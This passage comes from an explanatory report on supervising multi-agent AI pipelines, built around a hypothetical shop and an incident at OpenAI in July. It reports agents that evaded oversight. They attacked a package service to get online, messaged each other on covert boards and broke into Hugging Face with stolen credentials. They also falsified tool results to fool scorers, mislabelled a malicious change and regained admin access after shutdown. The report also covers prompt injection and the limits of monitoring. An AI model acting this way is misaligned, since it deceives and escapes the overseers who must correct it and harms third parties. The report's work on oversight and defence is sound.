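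### Where an organisation's reach ends

All these measures assume that the shop controls the agents and most of the services they use. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Applied to the shop, the tiers look like this:

| Tier | Who can enforce a rule | What the shop can only inspect | What rests on contract |
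|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs all agents | The shop, for every agent and every service it runs | Outside records, such as the bank's log | The conduct of the bank and other suppliers |
| Federated governance: several organisations share agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared platform for what passes between them | Shared logs and records from other participants | How other participants set up their agents and use data |
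| Open environments: no common authority | The shop, for its own agents and services only | Whatever the other side reveals | Nothing, unless the other party has agreed to terms |

The federated tier would apply if the shop joined a marketplace where its agents bought stock from suppliers' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish what participants agree to by contract from what the shared infrastructure does. If the marketplace's software rejects any order that lacks the shop's approval, the rule is enforced in the sense used here. If a supplier agrees that its agents will not reuse customers' addresses, the shop has only a contract, because it has no access to the supplier's systems. The same can happen inside one company, since Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents.

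Other participants' records are also weaker evidence than the bank's log. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign the record of what its own agents did. A signature commits the supplier to its account but doesn't prove the account is true. Once an agent has closed a deal with another company, the buyer cannot reverse it alone. In the procurement example, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

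In an open environment, the shop may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could link them to only about 17,000 people. If the shop offered one goodwill refund per customer and counted each agent as a customer, one person could collect many refunds.

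A company can move into a less governed tier without deciding to. The shop may have designed its intake agent to talk to people, but some customers now send their own agents. An outsider can also draw an agent away from its channel. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. The instruction made the agent add a connection to the chat service Telegram, where it then answered messages from the attacker's bot. Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent connect only to listed services, and having it read web addresses from other parties as text without visiting them.

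### What closing routes costs

When a company closes a route, its agents also lose that route for legitimate work. A refund agent without a browser cannot read the courier's tracking page, so a person may have to check it instead. In their conversations with companies, Reid and colleagues found that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting details from documents or answering questions from a handbook. These limits make agents easier to control but less able to solve unusual problems. Many agents with broader abilities never get past the trial stage, because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list.

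OpenAI faced the same trade-off before July. Some of its research needed web pages or software packages, so the company provided access through the web cache and the package service, with stricter rules for some work.

Blocking one route can also lead agents to try another. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it depended on Google Drive files and the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get online by attacking the package service. OpenAI later found that such probing was especially common when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty, and that training had rewarded some agents for it. A company that removes a tool should therefore also change the tasks that need it, or give the agent an approved way to report that it cannot continue.

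The shop can close some routes with almost no downside. For example, it can withdraw the forgotten payment key because no job depends on it. At the other extreme, holding every payment until someone has verified the current plan would remove the risk that Zheng and colleagues describe, but urgent payments would miss their deadlines. Replacing the refund agent's browser with a tool that only looks up parcels falls between these extremes, since the agent would be less useful when a customer has an unusual problem. This is probably worth it for an agent that handles money, because a browser that can open the courier's tracking page can usually open the old payment provider's website too.

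## What a human can inspect, and how far the records can be trusted

The shop's supervisor finds the unmatched $620 payment to Dean. The bank's log shows that the money left and which key the payer used, but not whether the refund agent misread a message, followed another agent's request or lost track of an earlier step. To find that out, the supervisor has to read records from inside the workflow, some of which the agents wrote themselves.

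### Five kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | What it omits | Could an agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The sending agent | What agents told and asked one another | Anything they sent elsewhere, and whether the content is true | The sender chooses the content, and could change it later if the channel allows editing |
| Tool calls and results | The harness | What the agent requested and what came back | What a command set in motion afterwards | Not normally, but an agent that takes over its own machine can falsify results |
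| Chain of thought | The model | Reasoning before an action or answer | Anything that influenced the model but that it did not write down | The model writes all of it |
| Summaries | The agent, after the work | The agent's account of what it did | Whatever the agent overlooked or misdescribed | The agent writes all of it |
| Effect records | The affected system | What happened in that system | Why it happened, and who was using a shared key | Only if the agent gains control of that system |

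Messages are usually the easiest records to collect, but they can be hard to understand. The first message on the main board that OpenAI's agents used in July was a task name, a bug number and a few clipped words asking for ideas. Wijk and colleagues often saw other agents understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. A human reader needed the surrounding transcripts to understand them.

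Tool records show what an agent started, but not everything that followed. For example, a script that one agent had left running posted a message to the board about three and a half hours after the last step in that agent's transcript.

An agent's summary can be wrong even if the agent is not hiding anything. The agent that posted that first message later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not recognise that it had helped prompt them. Other descriptions were dishonest. For example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change temporary network diagnostics.

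Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested whether agents' statements about responsibility match their behaviour. They put 800 agents in pairs. Each agent chose one of nine locations, where the more rewarding locations were also riskier, and the pair's result depended on the midpoint of the two choices. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. In an earlier study, people who gave more weight to their partner when choosing were also less likely to claim credit for successes and avoid blame for failures. This link was weaker among the agents, and it was no longer detectable after accounting for the distance between the partners' choices.

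Okada and colleagues therefore caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. Their evidence is modest because the link was fairly weak in people too and the study tested only one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, in an artificial game. Still, a supervisor has little reason to rely on an agent's summary when the underlying tool calls are available.

Effect records are the most independent of the five as long as the agents do not control the affected system. The July message board was stored in OpenAI's package service, so the stored folders were an effect record. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers running the service, so they could have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied the folders on July 20. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion in the transcripts and saw little reason for agents to attempt one, but they could not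 rule one out.

### Joining the records

A trace for one agent is a list of steps in order. For a workflow, software has to join several lists, which it can do if every step has an identifier for the task, a number of its own, and the numbers of the steps that prompted it (its parents). The trace for Dean's payment might look like this:

| Step | Parents | Agent | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
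| 1 | None | Intake | 10:02 | Reads Dean's request for $620 |
| 2 | 1 | Intake | 10:03 | Posts a refund request |
| 3 | 2 | Refund | 10:03 | Asks whether the shop has already paid Dean |
| 4 | 3 | Bookkeeping | 10:04 | Answers that it finds no earlier payment |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | Refund | 10:05 | Pays $620 with the payment key |

The payment has two parents because the refund agent acted on both the request and the bookkeeping agent's answer. A format that allowed only one parent would hide one of these influences. The refund agent's software should also send the task identifier to the bank with the payment, so the supervisor can match the bank's entry to step 5. If the agent pays by an unplanned route, the identifier will probably be missing, and the supervisor will have to match the payment by time and amount.

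A useful trace also contains what each agent read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected traces that include each step's complete input and output, any tool logs, the agents' prompts and the system's design. They placed a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response, so the agents did not have to report anything and the researchers did not have to change them.

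Timestamps can be hard to recover later. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times, but none for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also drew more heavily on stretches with many known times.

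That is accurate enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but it can't show which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart. That order could matter when two refund agents draw on the same daily limit. The counters that Venkatraman and Singh attach to messages would help if one agent had received a message from the other between the two actions, but not if the agents acted independently.

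### Readable logs and an unclear decision

A supervisor may be unable to explain a joint decision even with a complete log for every agent. Reid and colleagues call this problem "oversight illegibility". The planning and deliberation behind a decision are spread across several agents' contexts and hand-offs, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning.

Suppose the shop refunds $740 for a coffee machine that the customer never sent back. The intake agent's log shows that it passed on the customer's claim for the refund agent to verify. The refund agent's log shows that it received a complete request and checked it against the returns policy. The supervisor approved the claim after seeing that both agents had processed it. Each log looks reasonable on its own, but nobody checked whether the machine had arrived. To notice this, a reader has to compare what the intake agent expected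 the refund agent to verify with what the refund agent checked.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each hand-off include a short form for the supervisor, listing the objective, sender, receiver, delegated task and relevant context. If the shop's form also had a field for who confirms the return, the supervisor could see the gap before the payment. Reid and colleagues also suggest a diagram of how information flows between agents, and tools, such as Docent, that search, group, summarise and visualise traces.

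Reid and colleagues give no figure for how much such tools help reviewers, though the tools could plausibly save time. Their paper proposes a test that could measure the benefit. A company would periodically ask reviewers to reconstruct finished workflows, including what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. It would measure the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and count the hand-offs they missed. Giving the tool to only half the reviewers could show whether it improved their understanding or only their confidence.

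### How much the July investigators could recover

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was a demanding test of what humans can inspect. Wijk and colleagues had 1.2 million entries from the main message board, about 1,300 transcripts, six days on site and roughly $400,000 in model credits.

About 1.05 million of the entries were fragments of fewer than 6,000 files, and roughly 63,000 were separate messages. The investigators could pick these out from some 20 million entries in that part of the package service because agents began their messages with "zz". The agents did this for their own convenience, since their usual reading tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order and the prefix put messages at the top. Without it, the search would have been much harder. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the remaining entries, which did not look like deliberate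 communication.

The transcripts were a bigger problem because the set was incomplete. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this set had missed, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

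OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent in the July tests whose transcript mentioned the board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six more, and no author for one. They estimate that the final set contains a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

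Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' containers were reset. A reset returned an agent and its memory to an earlier state and removed its recent steps from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended too early.

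The investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified tool results only on their third visit, when they had the broader set of transcripts. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would have omitted this finding, even though OpenAI had chosen those transcripts for their connection to the attack.

Sampling from the board can also reveal missing transcripts, but not messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board captured at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package service. Agents also passed files to each other through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. The investigators' searches suggest that this was a small minority of the communication, but those searches covered only agents whose transcripts they had. An exchange between two agents that took place entirely off the main board would not have lowered any of the estimates.

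A company can use the same test on its ordinary records. Each month, the shop's supervisor could draw 100 payments from the bank's log and check whether the trace contains the step that produced each one. If seven have no matching step, the traces are incomplete or someone is paying outside the workflow. The sample would never include payments from the old account in shop (c).

### Falsified tool results

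At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that an agent had falsified. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have displayed the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result. The agents hoped such results would fool the automatic scorer they expected.

Many agents also edited or deleted log files on their own machines. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The transcripts did contain the falsified results, however, because the agents had changed them before OpenAI's software recorded them. Keeping logs where agents can't edit them is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the recorded results are true.

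To falsify results this way, an agent first had to run commands that appeared in its transcript, so a careful reader could tell where the results became unreliable. The transcripts also included all the output the agents received.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They searched for subtler ones and found none, and they argue that if agents had progressed to erasing all signs of tampering, some intermediate cases should have turned up. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because successfully concealed tampering would not appear in the evidence. The count of 96 is probably too low, because the search missed at least one agent known to have falsified results.

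OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contain altered results. Both could be true if OpenAI means only attempts to change a log after it was written, or if its graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

The shop's best protection is to record each payment at the payment service as well as on the agent's machine. If a transcript shows a $60 refund and the service recorded $740, the supervisor knows the transcript is wrong. A command that affects only the agent's own machine has no such second record.

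### Errors by AI analysts

Most of the transcripts were long, often millions of tokens (word fragments) each. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people, deleting messages and helping other agents. More AI agents then examined the results and wrote reports.

These analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool results, which the investigators found only through follow-up work and a dedicated search. A search for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten cases, of which three to six were real.

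The wording of a search also affected the results. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

The AI analysts' judgment was unreliable even when they had the right passage. The agent that described its malicious change as network diagnostics was plainly deceptive, but the first analyst did not make this clear. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

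The AI analysts also produced well over 1,000 pages in six days, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis for several of the searches. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have covered the same material in the time available.

Missed cases are harder to deal with than false alarms. A person can read ten flagged passages and discard the wrong ones, but can't read the millions that the search did not return. A company that uses AI to review traces could plant known examples of the conduct it is looking for and count how many the search finds. This would let it estimate the miss rate, but only for the kinds of conduct it thought to plant.

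### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Failure attribution is the task of finding where a failed run went wrong. A common starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from the paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. For each run, an automatic method has to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes what appears to be the same set of runs, which came from two agent systems that both used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

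The two usual measures are step accuracy and agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes step accuracy as the share of runs in which the method picks the right step. Agent accuracy only requires the method to pick a step by the right agent. This is easier, because if that agent acts 20 times, any of those 20 steps counts as correct.

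The decisive mistake is harder to define. Suppose a customer returns a $47 toaster and the intake agent writes $74 in the request. The refund agent is supposed to compare the amount with the order, but it pays $74 without checking. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, which here is the intake agent's. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to the missed check, so they would blame the refund agent.

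Both answers are useful to a shop that wants to prevent the next error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that several combinations of agent and step in a run can qualify as a decisive mistake. *ASCon* (2026) goes further and allows an answer with several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure.

Who&When has another limitation, which is that its logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete traces for 220 failures. It uses three systems, one of which is a single coding agent with several components. They then removed parts of the traces to see how much each part helped. The results below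 are for a method in which an AI agent searches the trace for itself:

| What the method could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system information | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Complete traces made the method much better at finding the step, but it was still wrong in about two of every three cases. Re-running the system helped a little. The method restarted the run from a suspected step, changed something there, and checked the result. The shop could do this only in a test copy of its system, because it can't send real refunds to find out which agent made a mistake.

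These figures also come from tests in which the method was given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with complete traces fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. A supervisor investigating a complaint may well not have that answer.

People do not always agree on the cause either. Before discussing the cases, Chen and colleagues' expert annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The language models Chen and colleagues compared included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so current models may do better, but some of the remaining error probably comes from cases with no single right answer.

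Other work from 2026 tries to improve the method. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps of a trace without a written analysis from a language model. Zhu reports that this finds the faulty step in Who&When more often than methods based on language models do, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. According to *DCFA*, existing methods get worse as traces get longer, which matters because the July transcripts were often millions of tokens long. The July transcripts also came from hundreds of agents acting at once, whereas exactly one component acts at each step in TraceElephant.

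Better records may help more than better methods of analyzing them. In Liu and colleagues' simulated attacks, the same language model named the responsible agent far more accurately when the records also linked each message to its use and effect. That study and the TraceElephant tests used different tasks and measures, but in both, the content of the records made a large difference. Companies should therefore log each agent's inputs and the links between steps, which are difficult to reconstruct after a failure.

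### Monitoring the chain of thought

The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts, so a monitor that reads it could warn a supervisor in time. OpenAI has extended this kind of monitoring from internal coding to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. Its monitors examine the reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity together for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something.

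OpenAI's claim that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in fits its own timeline. Agents first wrote on a new board at 16:01 UTC on July 8 and first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, about 60 hours later. To give more than 24 hours' warning, the monitor would have needed to raise an alarm within about the first 36 hours. The agents' reasoning in that period was explicit. For example, one agent that found the main board called it a "covert mailbox among agents".

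The claim is therefore plausible, but it is a company's statement about what its own system would have done, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. OpenAI also acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. A monitor designed after an incident should catch that incident, so doing so is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, which determines whether staff will still take the pages seriously after a few months.

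A more basic problem is that the written reasoning may be incomplete. Reid and colleagues consider it well established that a chain of thought does not necessarily match the strategy the model acts on. They still count the chain of thought among the best tools available, because the model uses it to work through problems and cannot solve some tasks without writing certain content down.

This suggests that monitoring works best against long and complicated misconduct. OpenAI's agents took days to plan their break-in to another company's servers, and much of that planning appeared in their reasoning. But the refund agent in shop (b) can misuse its payment key with a single tool call, which may need no written reasoning. A monitor would then have to detect the misuse from the tool call itself, and by that time only a gate could stop the payment.

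Missing evidence is also harder to interpret than existing evidence. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from people but a great deal about fooling the automatic scorer. The agents may rarely have considered human reviewers, they may not have written such thoughts down, or the AI analysts may have failed to report them.

How long this evidence remains useful may depend on how developers train models. In July, agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions, but a search found no attempts to manipulate their own reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why. One possibility they suggest is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models may have learned to write them without regard to whether a scorer reads them. If a developer rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless, the model could learn to write harmless reasoning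 without changing its behaviour.

For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the content of agents' messages and the scores from safety monitors out of any training signal. OpenAI plans to use reward models more widely to discourage misaligned behaviour during training. This could weaken its monitoring if those models judge the reasoning an agent writes as well as its actions.

Agents' reasoning could become harder to read even if they are not penalised for honesty. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to be more effective may favour compact notation over ordinary language. The July transcripts already contain passages that the investigators could paraphrase only with a warning that they might have misunderstood them. Messages between agents could change in the same way, or carry hidden signals in ordinary-looking text. Having software reword each message before delivery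 blocks many hidden signals, but not all. The supervisor should then keep the original message as well, because the reworded version does not record what the agent wrote.

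## How a human can pause, correct or stop a running pipeline

A supervisor who reads the shop's records while the agents are working may notice a refund that is about to go wrong. The supervisor can hold back the payment only if the designers made the software pause before sending it, and can return an agent to an earlier step only if they made the software save that step.

### An approval pause, step by step

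When the refund agent tries to pay $740, a well-built pause has six steps:

1. The refund agent proposes the payment as a tool call. Software outside the model records the call and its exact arguments without running it.
2. The software saves the workflow's state, including the steps the agents have completed and their results.
3. It stores the information that the supervisor will need, then sends the request.
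4. The supervisor decides, and the approval application returns the decision with an identifier that links it to the paused workflow.
5. The software checks that the approval is still valid and that the facts behind it still hold.
6. The payment service pays and records the payment, and the workflow continues.

Saving the state matters because people can take days to answer. In one of Amazon's services for running agents, a wait that blocks the regular health check ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS describes a safer arrangement, in which the workflow issues a token and pauses until the approval application returns that token with the decision. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer.

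Cloudflare can pause model-written code for human approval. After approval, the code restarts from the beginning, and the software supplies the saved results of any calls that had already finished so that they don't run twice. But this means an order lookup from before the pause returns its old answer, which may no longer be true.

### What can go wrong while the supervisor decides

Suppose the request goes out on Monday, the customer accepts a replacement machine on Tuesday, and the supervisor approves the refund on Wednesday. The amount and recipient still match the approval, so a payment service that compares only those details would pay a refund the shop no longer owes.

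The recheck in step 5 therefore has to read the order again. One way is to give each order a version number that goes up with every change, and to include that number in the approval. If the supervisor saw version 7 and the order is now at version 8, the request goes back to the supervisor. This also sends back requests after harmless changes, such as a new phone number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a service that similarly rejects out-of-date proposals at the moment of execution.

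If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends passing the request to another reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking suits a refund, because the customer can wait, but it would be a bad default for a request to cancel a fraudulent order before the van leaves. The software also has to close a request when it expires. Otherwise, the supervisor could approve a refund on the eighth day after a colleague had settled the matter another way on the seventh.

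Retries can cause a second payment. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same reference number, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this protection can fail with agents. In its example, an agent sends $500 to Bob under a random reference number and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint, a saved state from before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, so it sends the request again with a new reference number, and Bob receives another $500.

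In a test with a simulated bank, duplicate payments occurred in all 10 runs that were restored from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The test used a single model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so it doesn't show how often ordinary crashes lead to duplicates. But Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported repeated emails and charges.

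Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a malicious employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and has it delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both trials where the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

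The shop's payment service already keeps such a list, and rewinding an agent does not change it. If the refund agent retries the $740 payment under a new reference number, the service will still recognise the approval as used. Refunds below $500 have no individual approval, so the software should create one reference number per claim and reuse it for every attempt.

### Editing messages and plans

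If the refund agent has the right customer but the wrong amount, the supervisor needs to correct the work, not just approve or reject it. Two research tools from Microsoft show how a supervisor could do this.

AGDebugger, a tool for developers that Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) present in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, puts all messages between agents through one queue. The user can pause the queue or release messages one at a time. The tool saves every agent's state before each message, so the user can return to an earlier message, edit it, and rerun the agents from there. The original run stays available for comparison. The saved states are approximate. For an agent with a browser, they include the web address and scroll position but not everything happening inside the page.

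Epperson and colleagues gave eight people 30 minutes each to correct a five-agent team that had answered a question wrongly. Only two got the team to the right answer. The participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, and said it helped them understand what the agents were doing. More than half of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific.

Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. Later edits often had no obvious effect, and because a model's answers vary between runs, people were unsure whether a change had worked. Participants in a separate group of six spent about 10 minutes on average reading a failed run before they tried an edit. That may be acceptable for a developer with a finished run, but a supervisor of live agents would have to pause them before reading. The study used only two tasks, and all the participants came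 from one company.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lets the user make more of the corrections before the run. The coordinator writes a plan, and the agents start only after the user has edited or accepted it. During the run, the user can pause the agents or take over their browser. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval and scrolling never does. For less clear cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed.

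In a test on 162 questions, a second language model played the user. The agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information, including a human-written plan for each task. The agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain was its own work. The test shows that good advice helps agents finish tasks, but it doesn't show that a person would catch a harmful action.

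Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 real users supervising several tasks at once. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences. Changes made during the run worked less reliably, and one participant complained that the system seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do. Four participants wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action, and four wanted to change a completed step and continue from there.

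A third option is to change a proposed action before it runs. AWS describes a setting in which the agent's software hands a proposed tool call to the company's application, which can change the parameters. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly allows an approver to return a narrower permission.

### Newer tools and replacing an agent

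Research tools from 2026 offer more ways to intervene, but there is little evidence of how well people use them on live workflows. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) puts agents from different harnesses on one screen. The user can interrupt an agent mid-turn or edit its task, which the agent reviews when the turn ends. In a study, eight people answered questions about finished traces in 90 seconds on average with it, compared with 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people could correct running agents.

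*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that lets users change a plan by describing the change in words or editing the plan's structure. *AgentClick* (2026) lets people edit plans and email drafts and answer approval requests remotely, though its evidence consists of three walk-throughs.

AgentGUI can also switch the model behind an agent during a task, so a stronger model can take over when a weaker one gets stuck. It is hard to decide how much any replacement should inherit. A new refund agent that reads the old agent's whole transcript may adopt the same misunderstanding, but one that starts with nothing may repeat a payment. The shop could give it the original request and the payment service's list of completed refunds, which doesn't depend on what the old agent reported. The new agent should also have its own credentials, so the supervisor can revoke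 the old ones.

### What a rewind cannot undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context from the changes it has made to the world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but some of the changes will remain. In the shop, they fall into three groups:

| Kind of action | Example | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Adding a note to an order | Delete the note |
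| Compensable | Refunding a regular customer by mistake | Claw the money back, at some cost in time and goodwill |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | Warn the customer |

The same action can belong to different groups in different circumstances. Zhai and colleagues count a settled payment as irreversible, but for the shop, whether a payment can be reversed depends on who received the money. Disclosure is easy to misclassify because, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out, restoring the shop's copy of a file does nothing about the copies other people have.

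Zhai and colleagues also have a fourth group for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. This grouping understates the risk of web requests, since an agent can put private information in the address it requests.

Compensation comes from database research. A 1987 design called a saga pairs each step of a long job with a second step that makes up for it if the job fails. For a mistaken refund, the shop would claim the money back and correct the accounts. But the customer may refuse to pay, so the supervisor should not assume that a compensable action can be undone.

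A correction also doesn't have to restart the whole pipeline. If an agent has already paid a customer cash when the supervisor decides on store credit instead, the order lookup and policy check are still useful, so only the payment and later steps need correcting. Zhai and colleagues' rule is to return to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and that the software cannot exactly undo. In simulated tasks, this produced results about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

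Rewinding is harder with several agents. If the supervisor rewinds only the refund agent, the bookkeeping agent still has the messages it received and may act on them. Rewinding can also undo too much. Users of Cursor, a coding tool, reported that going back to a checkpoint also reverted the work of unrelated agents. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use. It can restore only the environment that the tool has saved.

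*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered had any rollback mechanism, and that mechanisms for undoing effects outside the system were rarer still. Before a rollback, the interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) shows the user which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

Deciding in advance which actions need a pause is therefore safer. Under AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the software notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval.

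### Why stopping one agent is not enough

Suppose the supervisor sees several bad refunds and stops the refund agent. More refunds may still go out for several reasons:

- The refund agent may have delegated some claims to a subagent, which is still running.
- Payment requests may already be waiting in a queue.
- Another agent may have its own copy of the payment key.
- A script may be running in the background, or the software may automatically restart any agent that stops.

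Posting "stop" on the shared channel would be only a request, like the STOP messages on the July board.

OpenAI needed several attempts to stop the agents involved in the July attack. After its repairs in early July, agents had a new message board within days. On July 19, agents in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access, although they ran on a different model and had not taken part in the earlier work.

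In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six groups of containers. OpenAI also stopped the cybersecurity evaluation and blocked it from starting again. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Yet on July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

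OpenAI's report gives no general order for stopping a workflow. Its experience suggests that the shop should block the agents' effects before hunting for every agent:

1. Freeze the payment service and every other service through which the agents can act. This also stops payments from agents that nobody has found yet.
2. Revoke the agents' credentials and unused approvals, including any payment key that the bank accepts.
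3. Turn off whatever starts new work, such as schedules, automatic restarts and the agents' permission to launch other agents. Hold the queues without deleting their contents.
4. Stop the coordinator, its subagents and their background scripts, using the software's list of running processes. Keep their logs and files.
5. Watch the bank's log for new payments, for at least as long as the longest delay in any schedule.
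6. Correct what the agents have already done, and restart with new credentials.

If the supervisor began with step 4, a subagent could keep making payments while the supervisor looked for it. But freezing the payment service may interrupt a refund after the payment but before the entry in the accounts. If it does, someone has to use the log of completed steps to finish the entry by hand.

The supervisor also has to know what to freeze. In shop (c), the supervisor could complete all six steps while a forgotten script kept paying refunds from the old account. The bank's log would show no activity, so the stop would appear to have worked.

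### What happens before the stop

If a coordinator runs 40 subagents and each takes two actions a minute, together they take 80 actions a minute. If the supervisor needs 30 minutes to stop them, they complete another 2,400 actions in that time.

Most of those would probably be harmless. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its business customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, the delay would allow about 19 irreversible actions, though the share in any particular workflow could be much higher or lower. If a gate holds every irreversible action for approval, none can take effect unapproved, however slowly the supervisor reacts. A fast stop therefore matters most for actions that no gate covers.

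OpenAI's rules after the July attack try to limit this delay. Its report from August 2026 combines rules that staff already had to follow with tools that the company was still building:

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify staff, with a goal of 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a concern | In place |
| Page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and let them end the experiment | In place |
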